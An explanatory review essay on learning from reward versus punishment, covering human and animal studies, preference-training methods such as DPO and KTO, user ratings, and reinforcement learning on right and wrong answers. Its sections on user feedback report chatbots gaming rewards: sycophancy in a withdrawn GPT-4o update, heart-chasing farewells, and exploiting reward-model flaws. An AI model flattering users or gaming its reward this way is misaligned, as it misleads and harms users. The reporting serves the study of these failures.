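Psychologists study these asymmetries by having people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, then estimating the learning rates that best reproduce each person's choices. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reviews such estimates and finds that learning rates are generally higher for good outcomes than for bad ones across situations and species.

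The pattern changes when people also see what they would have earned from the option they rejected. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, by Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, describes larger updates after good surprises for the chosen option and after bad surprises for the rejected one. This is closer to confirmation bias than to general optimism. With learning rates of 0.3 for these larger updates and 0.1 for the others, a person choosing between two identical coin tosses would come to value the rejected one at 0.25 and the chosen one at 0.75, and would keep choosing it.

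In their simulations, learners with this bias can earn more reward than unbiased learners. A simple positivity bias can also help when rewards are rare. If two options give a reward 10% and 20% of the time, a learning rate of 0.3 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.1 for worse-than-expected ones leads to average learned values of about 0.25 and 0.43. The gap between the options grows from 0.10 to 0.18, so a learner whose choices are partly random picks the better option more often. If the options give a reward 80% and 90% of the time, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04 and the bias is harmful.

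Some evidence from rodents fits this calculation. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* cites a study in which the learning rate for good surprises was about ten times the rate for bad ones when rewards were scarce. In the paper's own experiment, where mice pressed a lever for rewards, the ratio was only about 1.6, and two rates did not explain the behavior better than one.

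#### Is the bias real?

A person who keeps choosing the same option may be acting out of habit rather than ignoring bad news. If the fitted model has no term for habit, the repetition may show up as a low learning rate for bad surprises. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) examines this problem. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that detected both habit and unequal learning from good and bad surprises in people. In the 2024 paper's simulations of learners evolving in various environments, a positivity bias emerged more reliably than habit.

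Wrong assumptions about starting expectations can also distort the estimated learning rates. Suppose a person expects a new option to pay off half the time, but the model's expectation starts at 0. The fitted learning rate for good surprises may then be too large, because the model's expectation has to rise quickly to match the person's. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* studies this effect and notes that researchers disagree about the direction of the asymmetry. Other research finds that people learn faster from bad experiences and remember them longer.

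A more basic doubt is that these models usually compress everything a person has experienced into a few running estimates. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question this simplification in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, which builds neural networks into such models. If people use richer memories of past outcomes, a difference between two fitted learning rates may not correspond to any single process in the brain.

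Still, habit is unlikely to explain every result. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people received feedback from sources that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Relative to how much they learned overall, people gave more weight to positive than to negative feedback from all three sources, and this bias was smallest for the fully reliable one. Learners using Bayes' rule would have shown the opposite bias. However, the evidence was mixed, because the effect of reliability appeared only in this relative measure.

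I think the positivity bias is probably real in many choice tasks, but its size depends heavily on the task and the model.

### Dopamine and serotonin

The brain may handle punishment separately partly because brain cells cannot fire at a negative rate. Many dopamine cells fire in bursts when an outcome is better than expected and fire briefly below their normal rate when it is worse. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of this research, dopamine affects two pathways, one that promotes action and one that inhibits it. Parkinson's disease reduces the supply of dopamine. Patients without medication learn better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and dopamine medication reverses this pattern.

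According to a popular theory, reward learning depends on dopamine and punishment learning depends on serotonin. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* by combining 107 placebo-controlled drug studies in healthy people. The table gives the effect of raising each chemical, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

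| Measure | Dopamine | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from or sensitivity to reward | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Learning from or sensitivity to punishment | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Discounting of delayed or effortful rewards | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |

The first two rows support the theory, though the effects are small. An effect of 0.26 means that the average person on the drug did better than about 60% of the placebo group. The last row does not fit a strict division of labor, because serotonin also made people more willing to wait for rewards.

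The dopamine result depends on how Mkrtchian and colleagues classified the drugs. Low doses of some drugs that normally boost dopamine can reduce it, so the researchers reversed the direction of those results. When they used the drugs' usual classification instead, their conclusion about reward learning changed. Many of the studies also had a high risk of bias in how they assigned people to the drug or the placebo.

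Reward and punishment learning also interact. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* reports three studies in which punishments improved people's learning from rewards, while rewards had no comparable effect on learning from punishments. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* found that learning from punishment interfered with learning from reward, and that a drug that blocks dopamine removed the interference. The papers disagree about whether punishment helps or hinders reward learning, but both results are inconsistent with the brain having two fully independent learning systems.

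## Comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels

Learning separately from reward and punishment still requires a number for every outcome. Developers of language models usually ask people for simpler feedback, which is either to pick the better of two answers or to give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Fitting scores to people's choices

To learn from comparisons, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. They usually assume that the scores predict people's choices through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

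P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability that people choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |

Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one by the same amount. The change is larger when the formula gave the chosen answer a lower chance. If both scores start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, choosing A moves A's score to 0.5 and the other to −0.5. The formula now gives A a 73% chance, so choosing A again moves each score by 0.27. If 88% of people choose A, the scores stop changing on average once they are 2 apart.

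Because only the difference matters, scores of 3 and 1 fit the choices as well as scores of −1 and −3. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Comparisons also don't set a common zero point across prompts, so adding 10 to the score of every poem about spring and subtracting 5 from the score of every answer to a tax question would leave all the predictions unchanged.

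This is harmless when a program only has to choose among answers to the same prompt, but it matters when the program has to decide whether any of its answers is good enough to send. Developers could set a zero point by including "I don't know" among the answers people compare.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, has the same gap. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and uses β ln(π/π_ref) as an answer's score. Here π is the answer's current probability, π_ref is its probability under the reference model from before this training, and β is a constant. DPO's loss is the same whether training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, or cuts the chosen answer's to a half and the rejected one's to an eighth. In the second case, both answers have become less likely, and the lost probability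 has gone to answers nobody compared.

### What a label on a single answer adds

Unlike comparisons, thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Suppose four answers have true scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. A careful rater would mark the first two up and the last two down. A comparison would show that the first answer is better than the second, but these labels don't.

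Labels also depend on how strict the rater is, so two people who agree on every comparison may still give different labels to the answer with a score of 1.

Turning comparisons into thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels can introduce errors. For example, people might compare an answer that scores 3 with one that scores 1, and an answer that scores −1 with one that scores −3. If a developer gives each winner a thumbs-up and each loser a thumbs-down, the answer that scores 1 is labeled worse than the one that scores −1. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) called this conversion naive in *KTO* but used it for most of their experiments, and their method still worked well.

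### KTO and the psychology of losses

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. With their typical parameter values, a gain of $100 is worth 100^0.88, or about 58, and a loss of $100 is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.

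KTO applies a similar curve to labeled answers. For each answer, the program computes r = ln(π/π_ref), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It then tries to maximize the following value, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x):

- for a desirable answer: λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))
- for an undesirable answer: λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model would currently give. If the model makes a good answer more likely through a crude change that raises r for most of its output, z₀ rises too, and the value barely improves. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes the good answer. Sampling new answers to compute z₀ would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

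The curve also limits the influence of extreme cases. With β = 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 below the reference point has about 1/38 the influence of an answer at the reference point. This helps when someone mistakenly gives a bad answer a thumbs-up, but it also means that KTO may fail to learn from a good answer that is difficult for the model. DPO, by contrast, learns most from the comparisons the model gets most wrong.

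By default, KTO gives good and bad answers a weight of 1 each, so it has no loss aversion despite its name. When one kind of label is much more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising the weight of the rarer kind until the total weight of good answers is 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones. They suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a standard set of comparisons. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

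| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with only one answer from each pair | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO with no reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as much | 47.0% | 30.5% |

The setting in the last row is the closest one tested to human loss aversion, and it did much worse than equal weights on both benchmarks. The useful parts of prospect theory in KTO are the reference point and the shape of the curve.

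People also preferred KTO's answers to reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO, in 214 comparisons for each method. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. But the two methods did about equally well on one of the two main families of models. Even a plain reward of +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones, used with a version of PPO, matched DPO on every model except the largest.

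Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when comparisons are consistent, and KTO to do better when people contradict each other. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the original model is 100 times as likely to write B. With β = 0.1, DPO stops after raising A's odds relative to B by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, so the model still favors B. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing the model toward A, the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that following the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

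Later researchers have adopted KTO partly because it doesn't need paired answers. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual and cites KTO's robustness to unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

### Learning from good or bad examples alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, introduced a method called PMPO that separates the two kinds of label completely. The program maximizes

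α × (average of ln π over good answers) − (1 − α) × (average of ln π over bad answers) − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. At α = 1 the program learns only from good examples, and at α = 0 only from bad ones.

The last term is needed because of bad examples. As a bad answer's probability approaches zero, ln π falls without limit, so a program that learns only from bad examples can keep improving its objective forever by making those answers less likely. Good examples don't cause this problem because ln π reaches its maximum of 0 when an answer's probability is 100%.

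Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the only label is a thumbs-down for A.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 1.67 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Below 1.67 | No stable solution | | |

B and C keep their original ratio of 3 to 1, so the thumbs-down for A leaves the model's other preferences intact.

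Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. Learning from bad examples alone worked well if β was above about 1, but performance could collapse quickly without the distance term. Learning from good examples alone worked at every β they tried.

Their most striking result comes from a robot stacking objects. They trained a model on a log of 140,000 attempts, many of them bad, to estimate the value of each action. They then used these estimates to label actions in the first 40,000 attempts as better or worse than average.

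| What the program learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all attempts | 24 |
| Imitation and good labels | 26 |
| Imitation and bad labels | 77 |
| Imitation and both kinds of label | 93 |

The bad labels helped so much because they marked the parts of the log that the program should not imitate. The researchers had built the dataset to make this effect strong, and say it may be weaker in more natural settings. The labels came from a model trained on numerical rewards, so the experiment shows how much a program can learn from the sign of the advantage, but not whether people could supply equally good labels.

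In one test, a language model with 2 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad, so even four terrible answers would have produced two good labels. Learning from both kinds of label was faster than learning from either alone, and was competitive with DPO. It was also the fastest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, the model's answers began to get worse according to GPT-4, an independent judge.

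More recent work on training with automatically checked answers also supports learning from negative examples. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that training only on below-average attempts gave competitive results and largely preserved the variety of the model's answers.

### How often users rate answers, and why

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels cheaply from users, but few users give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), which the researchers attribute to the developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a website that reviews research papers voted on 2.5% of its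 27,587 comments.

Of the votes people did cast on the review site, 59% were thumbs-up. People who train robots also give more positive feedback than negative.

Unlike button ratings, users' messages to a chatbot are more often negative than positive. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the developers' messages, about 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive. Their explanation is that a user often has to point out a problem to get a better answer, but can move on without saying thanks. Someone who has already complained in writing may also see no need to press thumbs-down, which would make the button ratings more positive than users' actual opinions.

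A vote can also have several meanings. On the review site, most downvoted comments were false alarms, quibbles or unreasonable requests for detail. Users marked 41% of downvoted comments as "resolved", compared with 24% of upvoted ones, probably because many clicked "resolved" to dismiss comments they disagreed with. A program that treated "resolved" as a sign of usefulness would therefore tend to rate downvoted comments above upvoted ones.

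Praise can also be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large collections of chatbot conversations. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In one collection, many users praised the model to encourage it as they tried to get around its safety rules. Liu and colleagues found that simply promoting answers that drew praise and suppressing those that drew complaints can make a model worse.

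### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta tested users' heart reactions to messages as a reward for its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts because they were easy to interpret and because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which ones would, using a million examples in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%. They labeled every other message 0, which treated the lack of a heart as disapproval, even though most users had probably just not bothered to react.

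They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In a live test, hearts increased by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, compared with no weight. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more cheerful. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

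When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they say goodbye, so the farewell predicted a heart without making the answer better. The prediction model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

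### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

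This can happen when rewards are added together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the reward based on ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though the individual scores are the same.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of the measures in that user trial, so it was not an independent check on a model trained with the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response,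 which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over such problems even if user trials looked good.

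It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the problem came from the ratings, because several things changed at once. Later evidence from Anthropic's chatbot Claude makes it plausible that the ratings contributed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution or writing every message the user sent to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

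The ratings were also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgments in ways that went against their values, often because those users said they regretted it. A thumbs-down can therefore record harm that the user has noticed, but users who are still misled have no reason to give one.

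Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited this kind of harmful answer, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This selection did not substantially change the rate of harmful answers.

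## Training language models on right and wrong answers

Users rate few of a chatbot's answers, but an automatic check can mark every attempt at a mathematics problem right or wrong. With so many reliable labels, researchers can test separately what a language model learns from its correct and incorrect attempts.

### Comparing each attempt with its group

GRPO rewards each right answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0, then compares the attempts at the same problem:

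advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The table shows the result for groups of eight.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

On a hard problem where only one answer in eight is right, that answer gets a push seven times as strong as each wrong answer gets. On an easy problem where only one answer is wrong, the wrong answer gets the stronger push. The upward and downward totals always balance, so in the hard case one upward push of 2.65 offsets seven downward pushes of 0.38. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the advantages in the hard case to +0.875 and −0.125 but keeps their ratio the same.

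If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. This wastes little when the model has already mastered the problem, but all-wrong groups come from the problems it most needs to learn. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 of 16 attempts 44% of the time. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16. Nearly 45% of the groups had no right answer early in training, and about 35% had none at the end.

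### Leaving out the right or the wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Xinyu Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on its right answers, each rewarded +1, and another only on its wrong answers, each rewarded −1. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics. It made eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. They did not subtract a group average from the rewards.

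The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 256. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 measures whether it can find a solution at all.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC 2023, k = 1 | AMC 2023, k = 256 |
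|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| Both, with right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

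Training on right answers raised pass@1 on all three tests, but the trained model scored below the starting model when both had many attempts. On MATH, it was already behind at four attempts (k = 4). Training only on wrong answers raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, and the model never scored below the starting model.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement at every k up to 256, which slightly overstates the result. At k = 256, the model trained on wrong answers only matched the starting model on MATH and AMC 2023, although the starting model had already solved every AMC problem. On AIME 2025, the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is a rise from 14 to 16 problems solved out of 30. The loss at high k from training on right answers is better established, since it appears on all three tests and is large on MATH.

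The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but the researchers switched it off. Training on right answers did not improve the model and clearly lowered its scores on MATH and AMC 2023. Training on wrong answers brought pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model gets with thinking switched on. GRPO reached 93.9%.

### Why the two kinds of training differ

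Under the plain policy-gradient rule, training only on right answers is equivalent to using a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a baseline of 0. Training only on wrong answers is equivalent to using the same reward with a baseline of 1. Because the two differ only in their baseline, their average update is the same.

Training on right answers and training on wrong answers differ in how individual updates vary. Suppose a problem has two right solutions, A and B, each of which the model writes 40% of the time, and a wrong one, C, which it writes 20% of the time. With a step size of 1, training on right answers raises A's score by 0.6 whenever the model writes A and lowers it by 0.4 whenever the model writes B. The average change is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. Training on wrong answers raises A's score by 0.4 whenever the model writes C, so the average change is also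 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

When a problem has two equally good answers, A and B, rewarding right answers makes one more likely at the expense of the other. If the model happens to write A first, A becomes more likely, so the model writes it more often and is rewarded for it again. B may disappear. If A and B are two methods, a model that has lost B will fail on new problems where only B works, however many attempts it gets. Penalizing wrong answers makes both A and B more likely.

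This is the committal behavior that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines. It probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of training, though practical programs modify the plain rule in ways that could add to the difference.

Zhu and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell quickly when the model trained on right answers and stayed close to its original level when it trained on wrong ones. With PPO and GRPO, entropy was in between.

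Their own explanation is about single tokens. When a penalty lowers a token's probability, the lost probability goes to the alternatives the model already considered likely, as in the earlier example with three actions. They also note that a penalty barely affects tokens with a very high probability, because the change in a token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. The score of a token with a probability of 99% changes one fiftieth as much as the score of a token with a probability of 50%. The model therefore keeps its ordinary grammar even when the wrong solutions containing it are penalized.

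Training on wrong answers also stops by itself once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, whereas training on right answers keeps reinforcing solutions the model has mastered. A bonus for high entropy, a common alternative for preserving variety, lowers the probability of every confident choice, including correct ones, and raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context.

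The proposed remedy is to train on both kinds of answer but multiply the reward for right ones by 0.1, so that a right answer earns +0.1 and a wrong one −1. This gave the best or joint best score on MATH for every k up to 64, and on AIME 2025 for every k except 1. Training on wrong answers alone made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of updates, and adding the small reward for right answers fixed this.

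### Other models and methods

Yao and colleagues found further support using the same model and training problems. They kept GRPO's group average but discarded every attempt that scored above it. At k = 256, the model solved 66.7% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 46.7% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of six problems. At k = 1, the two methods were nearly equal, at 9.5% and 9.2%.

GSPO is a related method that limits updates for whole attempts rather than single tokens. With the same change, its score at k = 256 fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. On AIME 2024, all four methods solved 73.3% of the problems. The benefit at high k therefore depends on the algorithm and the test, even with the same model.

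Results from other models are less favorable. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used DAPO as a reference, a variant of GRPO that learns from both right and wrong answers and skips groups in which every attempt got the same result.

| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
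|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Learned to guess answers without reasoning | Made no steady progress and sometimes wrote garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained on another model's reasoning | Became worse | Became worse |

Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues had used, clearly benefited from training on just right or just wrong answers. Even that model only matched DAPO at k = 32 when trained on wrong answers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding holds only for certain models. They suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B responds well because it was trained on so much reasoning before reinforcement learning.

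This is a partial failure to replicate, but the two studies also trained differently. Judging by their batch sizes, Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of attempts, while Zhu and colleagues made four. Tang and colleagues' later updates therefore penalized mistakes made by a noticeably older version of the model, which is riskier. Tang and colleagues also trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues reported to appear.

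The weighted method did better in the same study, beating DAPO by an average of 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points across five tests on each of the three models. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the ratio between them seemed to matter. The best of the ratios they tried gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones, a much milder imbalance than a ratio of 0.1.

They also counted how many short word sequences in each attempt were new and how many had appeared in earlier right answers. Training on wrong answers produced the most new sequences, while training on right answers produced the most sequences from earlier right answers. They interpret new sequences as discovery, but garbled text would also count as new.

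*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) estimates how strongly each token in an attempt influenced the final answer, then gives influential tokens up to five times the normal weight and unimportant ones as little as half. Pala, Toh and Poria trained on every attempt but applied these weights to only the right ones, only the wrong ones, or both. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

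| Attempts with weighted tokens | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Right attempts | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Wrong attempts | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| All attempts | 58.2% | 58.8% |

Finding the important tokens helped most in wrong attempts. A right solution usually depends on many steps about equally, and the token weights in the middle of right attempts were nearly uniform. The weights in the middle of wrong attempts were higher, possibly because they clustered around the mistake.

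Pala and colleagues take the poor result for right attempts as a sign that positive reinforcement alone is not enough. The experiment can't show this, because every version also learned from wrong attempts. The size of the lead of "wrong attempts" over "all attempts" is also uncertain. On Qwen3-8B, nearly half of it comes from one test, where the model got 43 of 90 attempts right instead of 35. The paper's headline gains also come from the version that did best on these same tests.

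The main experiments in all these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly from the Qwen family, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

### How a penalty can hurt right answers

A wrong solution often shares most of its steps with a right one. The penalty for a wrong answer applies to every token in the attempt, so it also makes the correct steps less likely.

Suppose a model takes nine steps that are fine and a tenth that decides the answer. At each of the first nine, it picks the usual step 70% of the time and one alternative otherwise. At the tenth, it is right half the time. The right and wrong solutions that take the usual step all nine times each have a probability of 0.7⁹ × 0.5, or about 2.0%. The model writes the wrong one and receives a reward of −1, and the policy-gradient rule updates every step with a step size of 0.1.

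The probability of a correct tenth step rises from 50% to 52.5%, but the probability of each shared step falls from 70% to 68.7%. As a result, the probability of the wrong solution drops to 1.6%, as intended, but that of the right solution also drops, to 1.8%. The lost probability goes to solutions that start differently and may be worse. If each shared step had started at 90%, the right solution would have risen from 19.4% to 20.0%. The risk of making the right solution less likely is therefore greatest in long solutions with many uncertain steps.

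GRPO's group average prevents a net penalty on steps that right and wrong attempts share. If one of eight equally long attempts is right and all eight begin with the same nine steps, the upward push of 2.65 on those steps cancels the seven downward pushes of 0.38, so only the tenth step changes. Training on wrong answers alone removes this protection, and rewarding right answers with +0.1 restores little of it on hard problems. The garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base is what one would expect if penalties keep pushing a model away from sensible steps and nothing offsets them.

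Rewarding right answers causes the opposite problem, because a successful attempt can contain mistakes. Yao and colleagues found attempts in which the model wrote faulty code, identified the error and still reached the right answer. Ordinary GRPO reinforced the faulty code along with the recovery. In one example after training, the GRPO model kept making the same type of programming error. The model trained only on below-average attempts made fewer such errors.

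### Choosing which mistakes to penalize

One way to limit the damage is to penalize mistakes according to how confident the model was. The method of Feng and colleagues, called LENS, treats the model's probability for an answer as an implicit prediction that the answer is correct. The penalty for a wrong answer equals the odds implied by this prediction:

penalty = π / (D − π)

Here π is the model's probability for the answer, and D is a number for each problem that is smaller when more answers are correct. π/D is the implied chance that the answer is correct. The penalty is 4 if that chance is 80% and 0.25 if it is 20%. Feng and colleagues derive this formula from the standard statistical method for fitting such predictions to data.

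The penalties differ within a group even when every answer is wrong, so the model can learn from groups that provide no training signal under GRPO. In practice, the program uses the average probability per token, because any long answer has a tiny total probability. For an all-wrong group, it sets D to twice the highest such average in the group.

Suppose the model writes four wrong answers, with average confidence of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their penalties are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. After the program subtracts the group's average, the four advantages are about −0.27, −0.07, +0.10 and +0.23. The model becomes more likely to write the two answers it was least sure of, even though they are also wrong, which encourages it to try something else. LENS treats this signal as weak, so it divides it by the group size and multiplies the result by 0.25.

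On MATH, LENS raised the pass@1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 54.1% to 56.6% and its pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%, averaged over two training runs. A smaller Qwen model improved by 1.5 points on pass@1 and 1.8 points on pass@16. The gains were larger on harder problems, where it is most common for every answer in a sampled group to be wrong.

Tang and colleagues apply a similar idea to single tokens. Early in training, their method doubles the weight of the highest-confidence tokens in wrong attempts and the lowest-confidence tokens in right ones. Both changes preserve variety in the model's output, and the extra weight falls to zero over 200 steps. The method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on three mathematics tests from 48.3% to 53.2%. Removing the extra weight from either the right or the wrong attempts lowered the score to 50.8%.

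Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, instead trained a separate model to produce more useful wrong solutions. Its reward was reversed and was highest for solutions that looked sound but ended in a wrong answer. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own right solutions to these plausible wrong ones. The table shows average scores on seven tests for models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

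| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Imitating wrong reasoning | 37.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO with wrong answers from a model trained using an AI judge | 38.7 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

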